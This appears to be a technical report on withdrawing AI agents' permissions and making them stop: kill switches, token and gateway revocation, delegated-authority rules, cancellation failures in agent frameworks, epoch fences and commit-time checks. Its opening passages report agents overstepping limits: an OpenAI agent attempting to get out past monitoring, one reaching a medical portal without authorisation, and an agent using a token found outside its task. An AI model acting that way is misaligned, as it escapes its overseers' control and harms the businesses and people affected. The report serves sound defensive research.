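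Detection can also take far longer than 15 minutes. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found similar cases which its monitoring had rated as less severe than expected. An agent's failure to obtain the information it sought sometimes counted as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services. In a separate incident on 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and informed the Australian government 30 days after that.

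Few companies block agents without a human decision. PYMNTS cites a January survey by the Cloud Security Alliance of 418 security and IT staff. Only 11% said their company automatically blocks agents that exceed their task. Another 38% said it holds the action until somebody approves it, and 24% said it only logs the action. A slow reviewer delays work that is waiting for approval, which can cause a coverage gap. If the company only logs the action, the agent carries on until somebody reads the log.

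An automatic block removes most of the decision time, but a false alarm ends legitimate work. The warehouse could limit that disruption by automatically suspending only orders, so that the agent can still read stock levels, and letting the officer decide whether to restore orders. It would also have to test the block regularly. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed, the delay became long.

### Cutting off the model, the token, the gateway or the network

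An agent can be cut off at several points. The US security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. In its press release, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the corporate network. An authorised administrator triggers the switch, and an audit trail records every use. CrowdStrike says the switch stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", the computer on which the agent runs.

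CrowdStrike's web page for the product, *Falcon Guardian*, defines the switch more narrowly, as a control that cuts off access to designated AI models and providers through a gateway. It lists the ability to cut off one type of agent at a time as "coming soon".

This kind of cut breaks the connection between the agent and its model, while the warehouse's gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Without a model, the agent can't choose new actions, so it soon stops ordering. But its token remains valid, and a script the agent started earlier can still use it. The packaging sub-agent can also continue if it runs on another provider's model. Every other agent on the blocked model stops, including any that the warehouse needs.

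| Where to cut | What stops | What can carry on | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent's choice of new actions | Scripts it has started, and anybody else who holds its token | Every agent that uses the blocked model or provider |
| Token | Calls with that token, once the gateways have the news | Calls with any other credential the agent has or finds | Other programs that share the token |
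| Tool gateway | The agent's calls through that gateway | Calls that bypass the gateway | Nobody, if the block names only this agent |
| Network | Traffic between the agent's machine and everything outside it | Programs on the machine itself, and copies of the agent elsewhere | Everything else on that machine |

To stop the overpriced orders, the officer should start at the tool gateway, because a block there can apply to one agent and one tool without affecting stock readings. The officer should then revoke the refresh token so that the agent can't renew its permission and return by another route. Cutting off the model or the network makes more sense when nobody knows which credentials the agent has, as in the PocketOS case, where the agent found a token outside its task. Even then, a network cut prevents the agent from reporting what it has done or cancelling an order. None of these measures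 can undo an order that the supplier has already accepted.

Some competing products offer narrower controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a switch from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or withdraw its access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security offers one that disables individual agents without disturbing other work. Trust3 AI's switch can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Beyond these features, a buyer would want to know how many seconds an agent can keep making calls after the switch is activated. Neither CrowdStrike's press release nor its product page gives a figure.

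To block one agent, the gateway must also be able to distinguish it from the others. If the restocking agent logs in with the officer's account, blocking that account also locks out the officer. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents, manage them in small groups and assign each agent workload an identity, so that they can limit or revoke its access.

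Someone must also have the authority to press the button. IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have it when a model is part of business software, and warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. That would help in an emergency at the developer, but it wouldn't let the warehouse withdraw one agent's permission to buy paper.

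None of these switches speeds up detection. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, accepts CrowdStrike's comparison with car safety equipment but objects that "a brake doesn’t tell you when to press it". He thinks it is harder to identify the right agent in time, and to prove afterwards what it did, than to stop it.

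### What counts as a completed withdrawal

The officer's screen may show that a withdrawal succeeded even though it has gone only part of the way from the issuer to the tool. Liu and colleagues divide this route into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal | No message has left the issuer |
| C1 | The sender has stored a signed message in its outgoing queue | The message may not get through |
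| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message | The receiver may lose it before storing it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the message and stored it | The gateways may still allow calls |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | A call may still take effect, for instance because of a fault in a gateway |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any of these gateways during a fixed observation period | A later call, or a gateway missing from the list, may still cause one |

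They call a withdrawal complete when

`C0 and, for every gateway g: C4(g) and C5(g)`

Stages C1 to C3 aren't part of this condition because they only record progress. C5 requires evidence from the tool, such as the supplier's list of orders, because a faulty gateway might also misreport its own decisions. The receipts are still needed because, if the agent makes no calls during the observation period, the list will show no forbidden orders even if every gateway would have let one through.

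Liu and colleagues prove that no program can tell from stages C0 to C3 alone whether a withdrawal is complete. The issuer, the sender and the receiver can record exactly the same events in two runs with different outcomes. In one run, every gateway installs the refusal and rejects the agent's calls. In the other, the connection between the receiver and one gateway is broken, so that gateway still has the old permission and a call takes effect. A program that reads only the records up to C3 has the same input in both runs, so it must give the same answer. Answering "complete" would be wrong for the second run, and answering "not complete" would fail to confirm the withdrawal that worked in the first.

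The proof applies to any program. Avoiding its conclusion requires either evidence from later stages or a stronger assumption about the system. For example, suppose every gateway refuses the agent's calls after 60 seconds without fresh confirmation of the permission. Once the issuer stops confirming the permission, the officer can wait a minute and then rely on the gateways to refuse, whatever happened to the message. But whenever a connection broke, the gateways would refuse the warehouse's legitimate orders too.

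The researchers also built a monitor that applies their definition. Before the monitor starts, an operator fixes the list of gateways, the expected calls and the length of the observation period. The monitor then reports that the withdrawal is complete within those limits, that enforcement is only partial, that evidence is missing, or that a violation has occurred, a result that a late receipt can't change.

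The researchers compared the monitor with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed withdrawal. A rule that treated a withdrawal as complete once the receiver had stored it wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that required a receipt from every gateway wrongly passed five of the seven, and the monitor passed none of them. Because the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers, the test confirms that the monitor follows their definition of a completed withdrawal but doesn't measure how it would perform in a working business.

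### The 16-host test

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues rented 16 machines in one region of Amazon's cloud. Eight served as gateways, and the other eight ran the issuer and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a program that caused the fault. The issuer was Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server. Receiver A passed withdrawals on to four gateways and receiver B to the other four.

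Each phase of the test used the same 225 calls, 113 to receiver A's gateways and 112 to receiver B's. The researchers took the identities of these calls from earlier runs of an agent benchmark and mapped each one to a harmless effect, either a new file or a new database row. They counted effects by inspecting the files and rows directly, not by relying on the gateways' replies.

The experiment ran in 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. In each phase, the researchers ended a real login session at Keycloak, which sent the withdrawal to both receivers. In the fault phase, a firewall rule on receiver B's machine blocked only the messages from B to its gateways. Receiver B could still accept and store the withdrawal, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them.

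With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 6,750 calls across the 30 blocks. During the fault, receiver B confirmed and stored every withdrawal, yet 112 of the 225 calls in each block still took effect, for a total of 3,360. When the researchers removed the firewall rule, receiver B's gateways installed the refusal and no further calls succeeded. A second set of 16 machines produced the same totals.

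The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the 225, but the test layout fixed this percentage in advance, so it doesn't estimate how often withdrawals fail in practice. Receiver B served half of the gateways, and those gateways handled 112 calls. If it had served only one gateway, about an eighth of the calls would have taken effect. The test shows that some gateways can still allow every call after a withdrawal has been confirmed and stored. The recovery phase rules out permanent damage to those gateways as the cause.

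Changing the delivery method doesn't necessarily repair this. In a smaller experiment, receiver B collected its messages by polling. Its gateway allowed calls before the poll and refused all 225 afterwards, so polling works when the rest of the path works. But polling can't recover a message that the issuer has already pushed and marked as delivered, because it is no longer waiting. Liu and colleagues conclude that either a missing gateway receipt should trigger the repair or the message should stay in the queue until the receipts arrive.

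The researchers repeated the experiment on a single machine, with different software for checking permissions and causing the fault, and found the same gap. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect after the receiver had stored the withdrawal. A peculiarity of the original gateways is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the researchers wrote the connecting software in both experiments.

### The live-agent test

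A fixed list of calls can't show how an agent reacts when a gateway refuses one, so Liu and colleagues ran an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks with files and databases, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agent attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: no withdrawal, a withdrawal with normal delivery, and a withdrawal that the receivers stored but the gateways didn't enforce.

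The withdrawal came after the agent's first tool call had finished but before the agent received the result. The researchers waited until both receivers had verified the message, then let the agent continue. It could try again, switch tools, make a new plan or stop.

| | Normal delivery | Withdrawal stored but not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
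| Effects after withdrawal | 0 | 145, in 16 runs |

Of the 145 effects, 66 changed files and 79 changed databases. In two of the runs with the fault, the agent made further calls without changing anything, and in two others it stopped by itself. A missed withdrawal therefore lets the agent cause effects, but whether it does depends on what it was about to do.

The two call totals are not a fair comparison of risk, because the refusals changed the agent's behaviour. After a refusal it made fewer than two further calls per run on average, compared with about 19 when the gateways let it continue. This agent gave up quickly, but a more persistent one might have searched for another credential, which the experiment did not examine. The tested agent passed the benchmark's check in only four of the 60 runs, so the results concern attempted calls and their effects in mostly unsuccessful runs.

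### What the researchers expected and did not find

Liu and colleagues also report two hypotheses that failed. One was about combining pushed events with independent repair, in which gateways that miss a message can get it from one another or from a readable log. The researchers simulated this combination and nine other mechanisms with 1,000 gateways, using simplified models instead of real products. To pass, a mechanism had to deliver an explicit withdrawal to every gateway, leave evidence for auditors and avoid blocking legitimate work, while keeping stale calls and network traffic within fixed limits.

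The table gives the results for six of the mechanisms when the simulation cut off the direct updates to 20% of the gateways.

| Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|
| Pushed events with independent repair | Passed, with 0.877 stale calls and 8.001 messages per gateway |
| Polling a signed log every ten seconds | Passed, with 50.549 stale calls and 6.001 messages per gateway |
| Pushed events alone, in the style of CAEP | Failed: only 80% completeness and no evidence for auditors |
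| Expiry after 60 seconds | Failed: no explicit withdrawal and no evidence for auditors |
| Lookup for every call, refusing on error | Failed: 20% loss of availability and 600 messages per gateway |
| Lookup for every call, allowing on error | Failed: no explicit withdrawal and 600 messages per gateway |

The combination with repair reduced stale calls by 98% compared with log polling. But when the simulation cut off 50% of the gateways, it needed 9.501 messages per gateway, exceeding the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance. Log polling stayed within the limit. The researchers kept the failure in their results. The combination still had far fewer stale calls, at 1.663 per gateway, so whether exceeding the limit matters to a company depends on what messages cost there.

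The pass conditions also determine many of the results in the table. Expiry was bound to fail because it sends no explicit withdrawal, although it ends a permission within a minute without any message. Expiry might be good enough for a warehouse that can tolerate 120 stale calls and doesn't need to prove when each gateway stopped.

The other failed hypothesis was that a schedule based on each target's risk would do better than treating all targets alike. The researchers tested this on 204 task runs from the MCPMark benchmark and required a 30% improvement on measures of both harm and unauthorised effects. Both estimates were slightly worse with the risk-based schedule, though the uncertainty around the harm estimate was large enough to include a benefit. This work therefore provides no evidence that a company can safely send withdrawals to its riskiest tools first and leave the rest for later.

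### What to do while a receipt is missing

The officer needs a plan for a withdrawal that stops partway. Suppose the warehouse has three gateways and only two confirm that they have blocked the agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system with high-impact tools could pause new calls until the third gateway confirms, check each call directly with the issuer, or end the affected parts of the task. Their experiments don't show that one policy is best for every application.

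At the warehouse, a direct check with the issuer is the least disruptive option, but the gateway that sent no receipt may be unable to reach the issuer for the same reason. In that case, the officer can ask the suppliers to reject all orders from that gateway. This stops the agent's stale orders without waiting for the gateway to respond, but it also blocks orders from every other agent that uses the gateway, so the officer has to move their work to the two gateways that have confirmed the block.

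## Why can delegated or unfinished work continue after withdrawal?

Blocking the restocking agent at every gateway stops its own calls, but it may already have passed some of its permission to the packaging sub-agent. It may also have scheduled an order for midnight, or sent one that a supplier hasn't processed yet. The purchasing officer has to decide which delegated permissions should end, and then stop the work already under way.

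### Which delegated permissions should end

Suppose two agents have each given the packaging sub-agent permission to order boxes. The restocking agent did so to keep boxes in stock, and a dispatch agent, which sends parcels to customers, did so for urgent shipments. The officer now withdraws the restocking agent's grant to the sub-agent.

One rule is to withdraw everything below that grant. The sub-agent and any agents it has delegated to then lose all their authority. This causes a coverage gap, because the dispatch agent runs out of boxes even though nobody withdrew its grant. The alternative is to withdraw only the authority that depended on the restocking agent's grant, so the sub-agent can still buy boxes for dispatch.

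The meaning of withdrawing a permission was ambiguous before AI agents existed. Hagström, Jajodia, Parisi-Presicce and Wijesekera published a classification of revocations in 2001, and Zhu and Wang credit this kind of work with separating the different meanings of withdrawal.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for agents. Draw each agent as a point and each grant as an arrow from the giver to the receiver. The arrows start from roots, which are the sources of authority that everyone accepts, such as the officer. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid grants leads to it from a root. If G is the whole diagram and e is the withdrawn grant, the agents that lose their authority are

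`reach(G) \ reach(G without e)`

Here `reach` means every agent that a chain from a root leads to, and the backslash means "except". A program follows the arrows twice, once with the grant and once without it, and compares the results. The sub-agent keeps its authority because the chain through dispatch survives, so it appears both times. If there were no dispatch grant, the sub-agent would appear only the first time and would lose its authority.

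The same rule can also apply to agents that don't appear in a company's own records. Suppose the officer has since allowed the sub-agent to delegate, and the sub-agent has passed part of the restocking agent's permission to a printing agent at another company. A program that searches only the warehouse's records would miss the printing agent, which would keep its authority even if every chain leading to it ran through the withdrawn grant.

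If the sub-agent malfunctions, the officer may withdraw both of its grants at once. A program that tests each withdrawal separately against the original diagram removes nothing, because in each test the other grant still supports the sub-agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang sampled 39,991 sets of simultaneous withdrawals in randomly generated diagrams, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. The program has to delete all the withdrawn grants from the diagram before following the arrows.

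VERA lets the warehouse send signed evidence so that another company can check the result without access to the warehouse's full records. The evidence contains a valid chain of grants for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a complete list of the grants it has accepted, signed by the agent's operator. The list prevents the warehouse from hiding a surviving grant. With 2,000 agents, finding those that lose authority took about two milliseconds, and verifying the evidence took about half a second. A gateway would do this work when a withdrawal arrives, not at every tool call.

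The main test used 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single grant.

| Rule | How often it removed exactly the right agents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None in this test |
| Remove everything below the grant | 35.7% | Removed the shared agent in all 320 cases where another grant still supported it |
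| Remove only agents in the company's own records | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss crossed a company boundary |

VERA got a perfect score because the test used VERA's definition as the correct answer. The researchers also wrote the workflows, so the other percentages don't show how often companies would make these mistakes. Shared agents still seem plausible outside the laboratory, because 31 of the 47 workflow diagrams that the researchers extracted from 28 public LangGraph applications contained a step with more than one predecessor. This evidence is only indirect, since the diagrams show the order of the steps rather than who gave permission to whom.

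The rule assumes that either grant alone is enough. If the warehouse required both the restocking agent and the dispatch agent to approve box orders, withdrawing either grant should stop the orders, and VERA's formula would give the wrong answer. The two grants may also differ in scope. If the dispatch grant allows only $50 per order, withdrawing the restocking grant should leave the sub-agent able to place $50 orders but not $100 orders. The calculation therefore has to treat each permission separately, and it can account only for withdrawals that have arrived.

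### Permissions that lapse when renewal stops

Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* proposes leased credentials for swarms of agents. Regular heartbeats renew the lease, so the credential lapses when they stop, even without a withdrawal message.

Suppose the restocking agent renews the sub-agent's credential every 20 seconds and each renewal is valid for 60 seconds. If somebody shuts down the restocking agent, the sub-agent can use that credential for at most another minute. Zhu and Wang consider such credentials useful for limiting how long authority lasts after a controller is lost.

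In a chain of agents, these delays can add up. Say the officer stops renewing the restocking agent's 60-second credential. Just before it expires, the agent could renew the sub-agent's credential for another 60 seconds, so the sub-agent could keep working for almost two minutes after the officer's last renewal. A third level could add almost another minute. A designer can prevent this by making each delegated credential expire no later than the credential it came from.

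Heartbeats also cause coverage gaps. If the restocking agent loses its connection for a minute, a healthy sub-agent has to stop ordering for stock. It can still buy boxes for dispatch if the dispatch agent keeps renewing the other grant.

A lapsed credential doesn't stop work that no longer needs it. For example, a supplier that has accepted an order doesn't check the token again before packing the boxes.

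### What outlives a stopped agent

Zhu and Wang use "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority after the agent has stopped. The warehouse has several carriers.

| Carrier | Warehouse example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An order waits for another program to send it | That program, or the supplier, rejects orders under withdrawn authority |
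| Scheduled job | A timer places an order every midnight | Somebody deletes the timer, or the supplier rejects its orders |
| Reservation | A supplier sets aside 40 cases until the warehouse confirms | The supplier refuses to turn the reservation into an order |
| Callback | The supplier's system sends a message when paper is back in stock, and the message triggers an order | The warehouse's software rejects callbacks that the agent set up under its old permission |
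| Delegated credential | The sub-agent has its own token | The issuer revokes it and the gateways enforce the revocation, or it expires |
| Accepted order | The supplier is already packing the goods | Withdrawal cannot; somebody has to ask the supplier to cancel the order |

Because of these carriers, an officer can see the usual signs that a program has stopped while its work continues. Suppose the officer cancels the agent's task and receives a confirmation. The issuer revokes the agent's token, and the operating system reports that the agent's process has ended. All three reports are correct, but the agent had already reserved 40 cases and queued a message to confirm the reservation. A program on another machine then reads the message and completes the order.

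Deleting every program that handled the agent's work would stop this order, but it would also stop the shared sub-agent from serving dispatch.

### Why cancellation does not prove that work has stopped

Two standards for agents, MCP Tasks and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), include a cancel operation. MCP Tasks lets an agent start a long tool call and check on it later. A2A lets one agent give a task to another, often at a different company. Zhu and Wang explain that cancelling a task in MCP Tasks changes its recorded state, and that other systems may learn of the change later. A2A specifies an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended.

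In both cases, cancellation is cooperative, meaning that it depends on the remote program responding. Guaranteed cancellation would often be impossible. A supplier can usually discard a task it hasn't started. Once it has accepted the task, it may have put messages in its own queues or delegated part of the work. If the task is nearly finished, the cancellation may arrive just as the order goes through.

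A confirmation of the cancellation therefore shows that the remote system received the request and tried to act on it. Before relying on the confirmation, the officer would need to know whether the task has reached a final state, whether it started any other tasks, and whether the supplier can still accept orders from those tasks.

### How six agent frameworks handle a stop

Cancellation can fail even when the agent and its tools run on one machine. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the controls developers use to pause, cancel or time out an agent in six open-source frameworks.

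The main tests used no language model, so a model's choices couldn't affect the results. Khan wrote small programs whose tools made a log entry when a real effect would have occurred. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure, such as an effect that appeared after the program had reported a cancellation. The results were the same in at least three computing environments.

| Framework | Effect during a pause for approval | Effect after cancellation | Effect repeated after resuming | Effect after a timeout |
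|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No; it refuses timeouts on tools it cannot interrupt |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before the effect | Yes | No result | The caller waits past the deadline and the effect still occurs |
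| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes | Yes |

Whether cancellation fails depends on how the tool runs. If a tool would block the rest of the program, the framework runs it in a worker thread, which is a separate line of execution. Cancelling the agent's run didn't stop the thread, so the tool finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation. Asynchronous tools, which regularly hand control back to the program, did stop in the three Python frameworks where Khan reported a result for them. They didn't stop in LangGraph.js, because JavaScript can't interrupt that kind of operation once it has begun.

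Khan also found public reports of the problem. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow handler ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out.

Work can also continue while an approval is pending. Suppose an agent starts two branches in the same step, one that asks the officer to approve an order and one that places it. The framework pauses only the first branch, so the supplier can receive the order before the officer rejects it. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

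Khan then tested the approval problem with live models on LangGraph, running each of four models 300 times on three tasks that tended to produce parallel branches.

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Models produced the risky combination of branches in 215 of 1,200 runs, and the framework carried out the effect every time. The results therefore differed between models because some proposed such a plan more often than others. Newer models may propose it more or less often, but they can't change how the framework handles it.

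The 18% total doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose the tasks to provoke it. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup, although nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained several changes. The frameworks' makers may regard some of the behaviour as intended, but Khan claims that it differs from what an operator would expect a pause or cancellation to do.

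A more durable workflow system solves only part of the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, which records a program's progress so that work can continue after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat a completed effect, but a blocking tool that sent no heartbeats still produced its effect after cancellation. The tool stopped when it sent heartbeats, because Temporal uses them to deliver cancellations.

### A gate outside the framework

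Khan's repair, SoundGate, runs as a separate program. Before carrying out an effect, a tool sends SoundGate the identity of the agent's run and a fixed name for the effect. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the effect, or if it has already released the same effect. If the effect still needs approval, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise, SoundGate releases the effect and the tool proceeds.

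With SoundGate, a worker thread can keep computing after cancellation, but its request to place an order fails. SoundGate blocked the failures that Khan had measured in all six frameworks. In the 1,200 live-model runs, tools that used the gate caused no effects during a pause. In a small test of ordinary work, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median added delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

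This protection depends on every effect passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect the ordering tool to the gate, an order can bypass the check. Khan therefore ran the five Python frameworks inside a restricted network where tools could reach only SoundGate, and the operating system refused connections from a tool that had not been routed through the gate. With such restrictions, this mistake causes a visible fault instead of an unauthorised order.

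SoundGate can't recall an effect it has already released. If the warehouse sends an order to a supplier and then cancels the run, the order may still be in the supplier's own queue. To stop it there, the supplier needs a way to recognise that the authority behind the order has ended.

### How an epoch number and a fence work

An epoch number is a counter that increases each time someone withdraws or hands over authority. A fence is a rule at the tool that rejects requests with an old number. Zhu and Wang's procedure uses both. At the warehouse, it would work as follows.

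1. The issuer gives the restocking agent a grant with epoch number 7. Every token, queued order and scheduled job that depends on the grant carries the same number.
2. The officer withdraws the grant. In one indivisible step, the issuer retires epoch 7, raises the counter to 8 and saves a list of the tools and unfinished transfers that the withdrawal must cover. It will no longer issue, renew or widen permissions under epoch 7.
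3. Each supplier's ordering tool receives the withdrawal and stores a fence with the number 8.
4. An old order arrives with the number 7. A tool with the fence rejects it, even if the agent sent the order before the withdrawal.
5. Each tool reports which epoch-7 orders it accepted before it stored the fence, with a receipt for each one.

The basic test at the tool is

`accept only if the request's epoch ≥ the fence's epoch`

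A request that passes this test also needs a valid permission, and raising the counter to 8 doesn't create one. The officer has to issue a new grant before the agent can order again.

The fence protects only the tool that has it. If one supplier stores its fence two seconds after the withdrawal and another takes 30 seconds, an old order could still get into the slower supplier's system during those 30 seconds. The procedure allows this but requires the supplier to account for it. Each supplier decides from its own log whether an order came before or after its fence, so the companies don't need synchronised clocks.

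Orders in transit between two systems need separate records. An order can still be travelling when the warehouse correctly reports that its outgoing queue is empty and the supplier reports that no order has arrived. Zhu and Wang therefore give every transfer a unique identity. For each transfer the warehouse has sent, the combined record must show exactly one outcome: the supplier accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that some component enforces. Counting transfers isn't enough, because a duplicate of one order could offset the loss of another in the total.

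When the officer withdraws the restocking agent's authority, the shared packaging sub-agent may have an unfinished order that depends on it. The dispatch grant doesn't automatically cover that order. If it did, an agent with several grants could continue any withdrawn work by claiming permission from another grant. Zhu and Wang allow the order to continue only after a new authorization decision under the dispatch grant. The order must not change, and the issuer must record the new permission in the same step that replaces the old one.

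VERA's calculation would therefore show the officer that the sub-agent can keep working for dispatch. The fence and the transfer records handle the orders the sub-agent began for the restocking agent.

### What the late-effect tests found

Zhu and Wang call the desired result root-scoped authorization quiescence. In this state, one source of authority can cause no new effects at the listed tools, and the record accounts for every unfinished effect accepted before the fences. Other sources can remain active.

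The researchers tested the procedure with a separate worker program on a local machine. In the comparison cases, the worker confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The researchers then withdrew the authority, withdrew it and installed a fence, or did neither. After that, they sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before presenting the effect to the simulated tool.

| What the researchers did | Cases | What happened to the late effect |
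|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work only | 2 | The tool accepted it in both cases |
| Withdrew the authority without a fence | 1 | The tool accepted it |
| Withdrew the authority and installed a fence | 2 | The tool rejected it in both cases |

In the case without a fence, the issuer had ended the authority and would create no new permissions under it, but the effect could still go ahead because it was already scheduled and the tool still had the old rule. Adding a fence blocked the same kind of effect. Two more tests showed that the fence survived a restart and that a program holding old records couldn't bypass it.

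All 17 cases in the full set produced the expected results, and a separately written checking program agreed on each one. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the checksums to match. These results make a simple error in the original program less likely, but the same researchers defined the expected behaviour for both programs.

The tests involved no real providers and sent no network requests, and their effects were harmless local records. Labels such as MCP and A2A described kinds of service, not connections to working ones. The results show that a fence can stop late work in this implementation, but not whether providers would install fences or how quickly they would take effect across real networks.

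### When the verdict is "indeterminate"

The procedure returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the withdrawn authority can't cause another effect at the listed tools. "Not quiescent" means the evidence shows work that can still proceed, such as an order in a queue without a fence. "Indeterminate" means missing or conflicting evidence prevents either conclusion.

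A verdict can be "quiescent" even if the tool accepted an effect after the withdrawal. In one test, the tool accepted one effect before the withdrawal and another between the withdrawal and the fence. The verdict was "quiescent" because the tool later produced an exact receipt for both. The officer might still need to cancel those orders, but would know which ones.

Two of the 17 cases ended as "indeterminate". One involved a tool whose state the program couldn't inspect, and the other had a missing fence. Waiting longer doesn't by itself change the verdict to "quiescent".

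When a supplier provides no status information and no fence, the officer sees the same evidence whether the supplier has finished all its work or has a delayed callback that will place an order. Zhu and Wang prove that better analysis of that evidence can't distinguish these two cases. The records from stages C0 to C3 can't confirm a withdrawal for much the same reason.

The officer's next step depends on the verdict. If it is "not quiescent", the officer can stop a particular order or move it to another valid permission. If it is "indeterminate", the officer needs more evidence or has to isolate the supplier. The verdict may stay "indeterminate" indefinitely if the supplier never becomes reachable.

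### Checking permission at the moment of the effect

A withdrawal would be easier to enforce if the tool checked permission again just before an order became final. Computer scientists call the moment it becomes final the commit, and it may come long after the agent's request. If the warehouse approves an order at 9:00 and the supplier makes it final at 9:10, a withdrawal at 9:05 should stop the order.

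*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) defines the problem by comparing the permission at these two times. An effect has commit-time authorization if at least one valid justification supports it at the commit. The effect loses its authorization when

`authorized at request and not authorized at commit`

An action can remain authorized after one of its justifications becomes invalid. Suppose both the officer's grant and an emergency-stock rule authorize the same order for paper. If the officer withdraws the grant, the emergency rule still authorizes the order. If the grant were the only justification, the order would lose its authorization. The paper's proof, which the researchers checked with the proof program Lean, shows that whenever an action loses all authorization, at least one justification has become invalid, but that a justification can become invalid without the action losing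 all authorization.

Both the permission and the proposed action can change before the work is finished. If an order for $320 becomes $640 before the supplier confirms it, the approval for $320 may no longer apply. Checking only whether the officer's permission is still active would miss this change.

Zhu and Wang explain that the commit-time check requires fresh evidence of permission that comes before the effect and applies to that exact effect. If a system can't confirm this, it refuses the commit. They recommend including this check in a tool's fence. The check determines whether one effect may proceed, while the wider procedure accounts for the other orders and delegated permissions in the same withdrawal.

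To catch late withdrawals, the system that commits an order has to check permission. A gateway at the warehouse can check permission just before it sends an order, but the supplier may not commit the order for another ten minutes. A check inside the supplier's system could use the permission that applies then. A withdrawal could still arrive between that check and the commit. The supplier can close this gap by making the check and the commit a single indivisible step, so that its records place each withdrawal either before or after the order.

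Some tools offer no way to ensure that work stops after an agent's permission is withdrawn. Suppose a warehouse's agent emails orders to a small supplier that has neither a fence to reject orders after withdrawal nor a way to query an order's status. The warehouse can check the agent's permission immediately before sending each email, and it can block later emails. It can't make the supplier check again before packing the goods or prove that the supplier has no unfinished order. Writing "valid until noon" in the email helps only if the supplier enforces the deadline.

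For such a supplier, the officer has to limit the possible loss before the agent sends an order. A grant could allow only one unconfirmed order of up to $500 at a time, and the gateway would refuse another until the supplier confirms the outcome. If the officer withdraws the permission while an order is outstanding, the warehouse may still have to pay for it, but no other orders can be outstanding. The restriction slows ordinary purchasing, and the warehouse may run short of stock if the supplier takes a day to reply.

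## What should happen when the permission check itself is unavailable?

When the permission checker is down, a gateway can refuse a tool call (fail closed), allow it (fail open), or reuse the checker's last decision for a limited time. The best choice depends on what the call does, so one gateway may need different settings for different tools.

### What each choice does to a stock reading and an order

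Suppose the warehouse's checker goes down at 10:00 and returns at 10:40.

| Response | Reading stock levels | Placing an order |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent can't see which shelves are emptying | No order leaves, so nothing is overspent, but stock may run short |
| Allow | Readings continue, even if the officer has withdrawn the permission | Orders continue, including some that the checker would have rejected |
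| Reuse the last decision for ten minutes | Readings continue until 10:10 and then stop | Only a retry of an order that the checker has already approved can go ahead |

A gateway that fails open still applies the limits it holds itself. Under the restocking agent's grant, it would enforce the $500 limit per order and the list of four suppliers, and reject an expired token. The warehouse would lose the protections the checker provides, including the $3,000 limit on the total, the limit of ten orders, the comparison with the stock records and any notice of a withdrawal.

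Reusing an earlier approval works well for readings, because each one closely resembles the one before, but it is harder for orders. If the checker approved a $320 paper order at 9:59, the gateway can't rely on that approval to allow a $480 pen order at 10:01, because the first order used up part of the budget. The gateway could instead store the facts behind the decision, such as the money left, and subtract each order itself. With several gateways, each would need its own share of the budget.

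A time limit on reuse may also run out long before anyone repairs the checker. BTW Media reports that a fault on 2 June 2019 shut down the software controlling Google's network in several places. The network kept carrying traffic on its last settings, which is called failing static. After several minutes it lost the routes between the affected locations, and the disruption lasted more than three hours.

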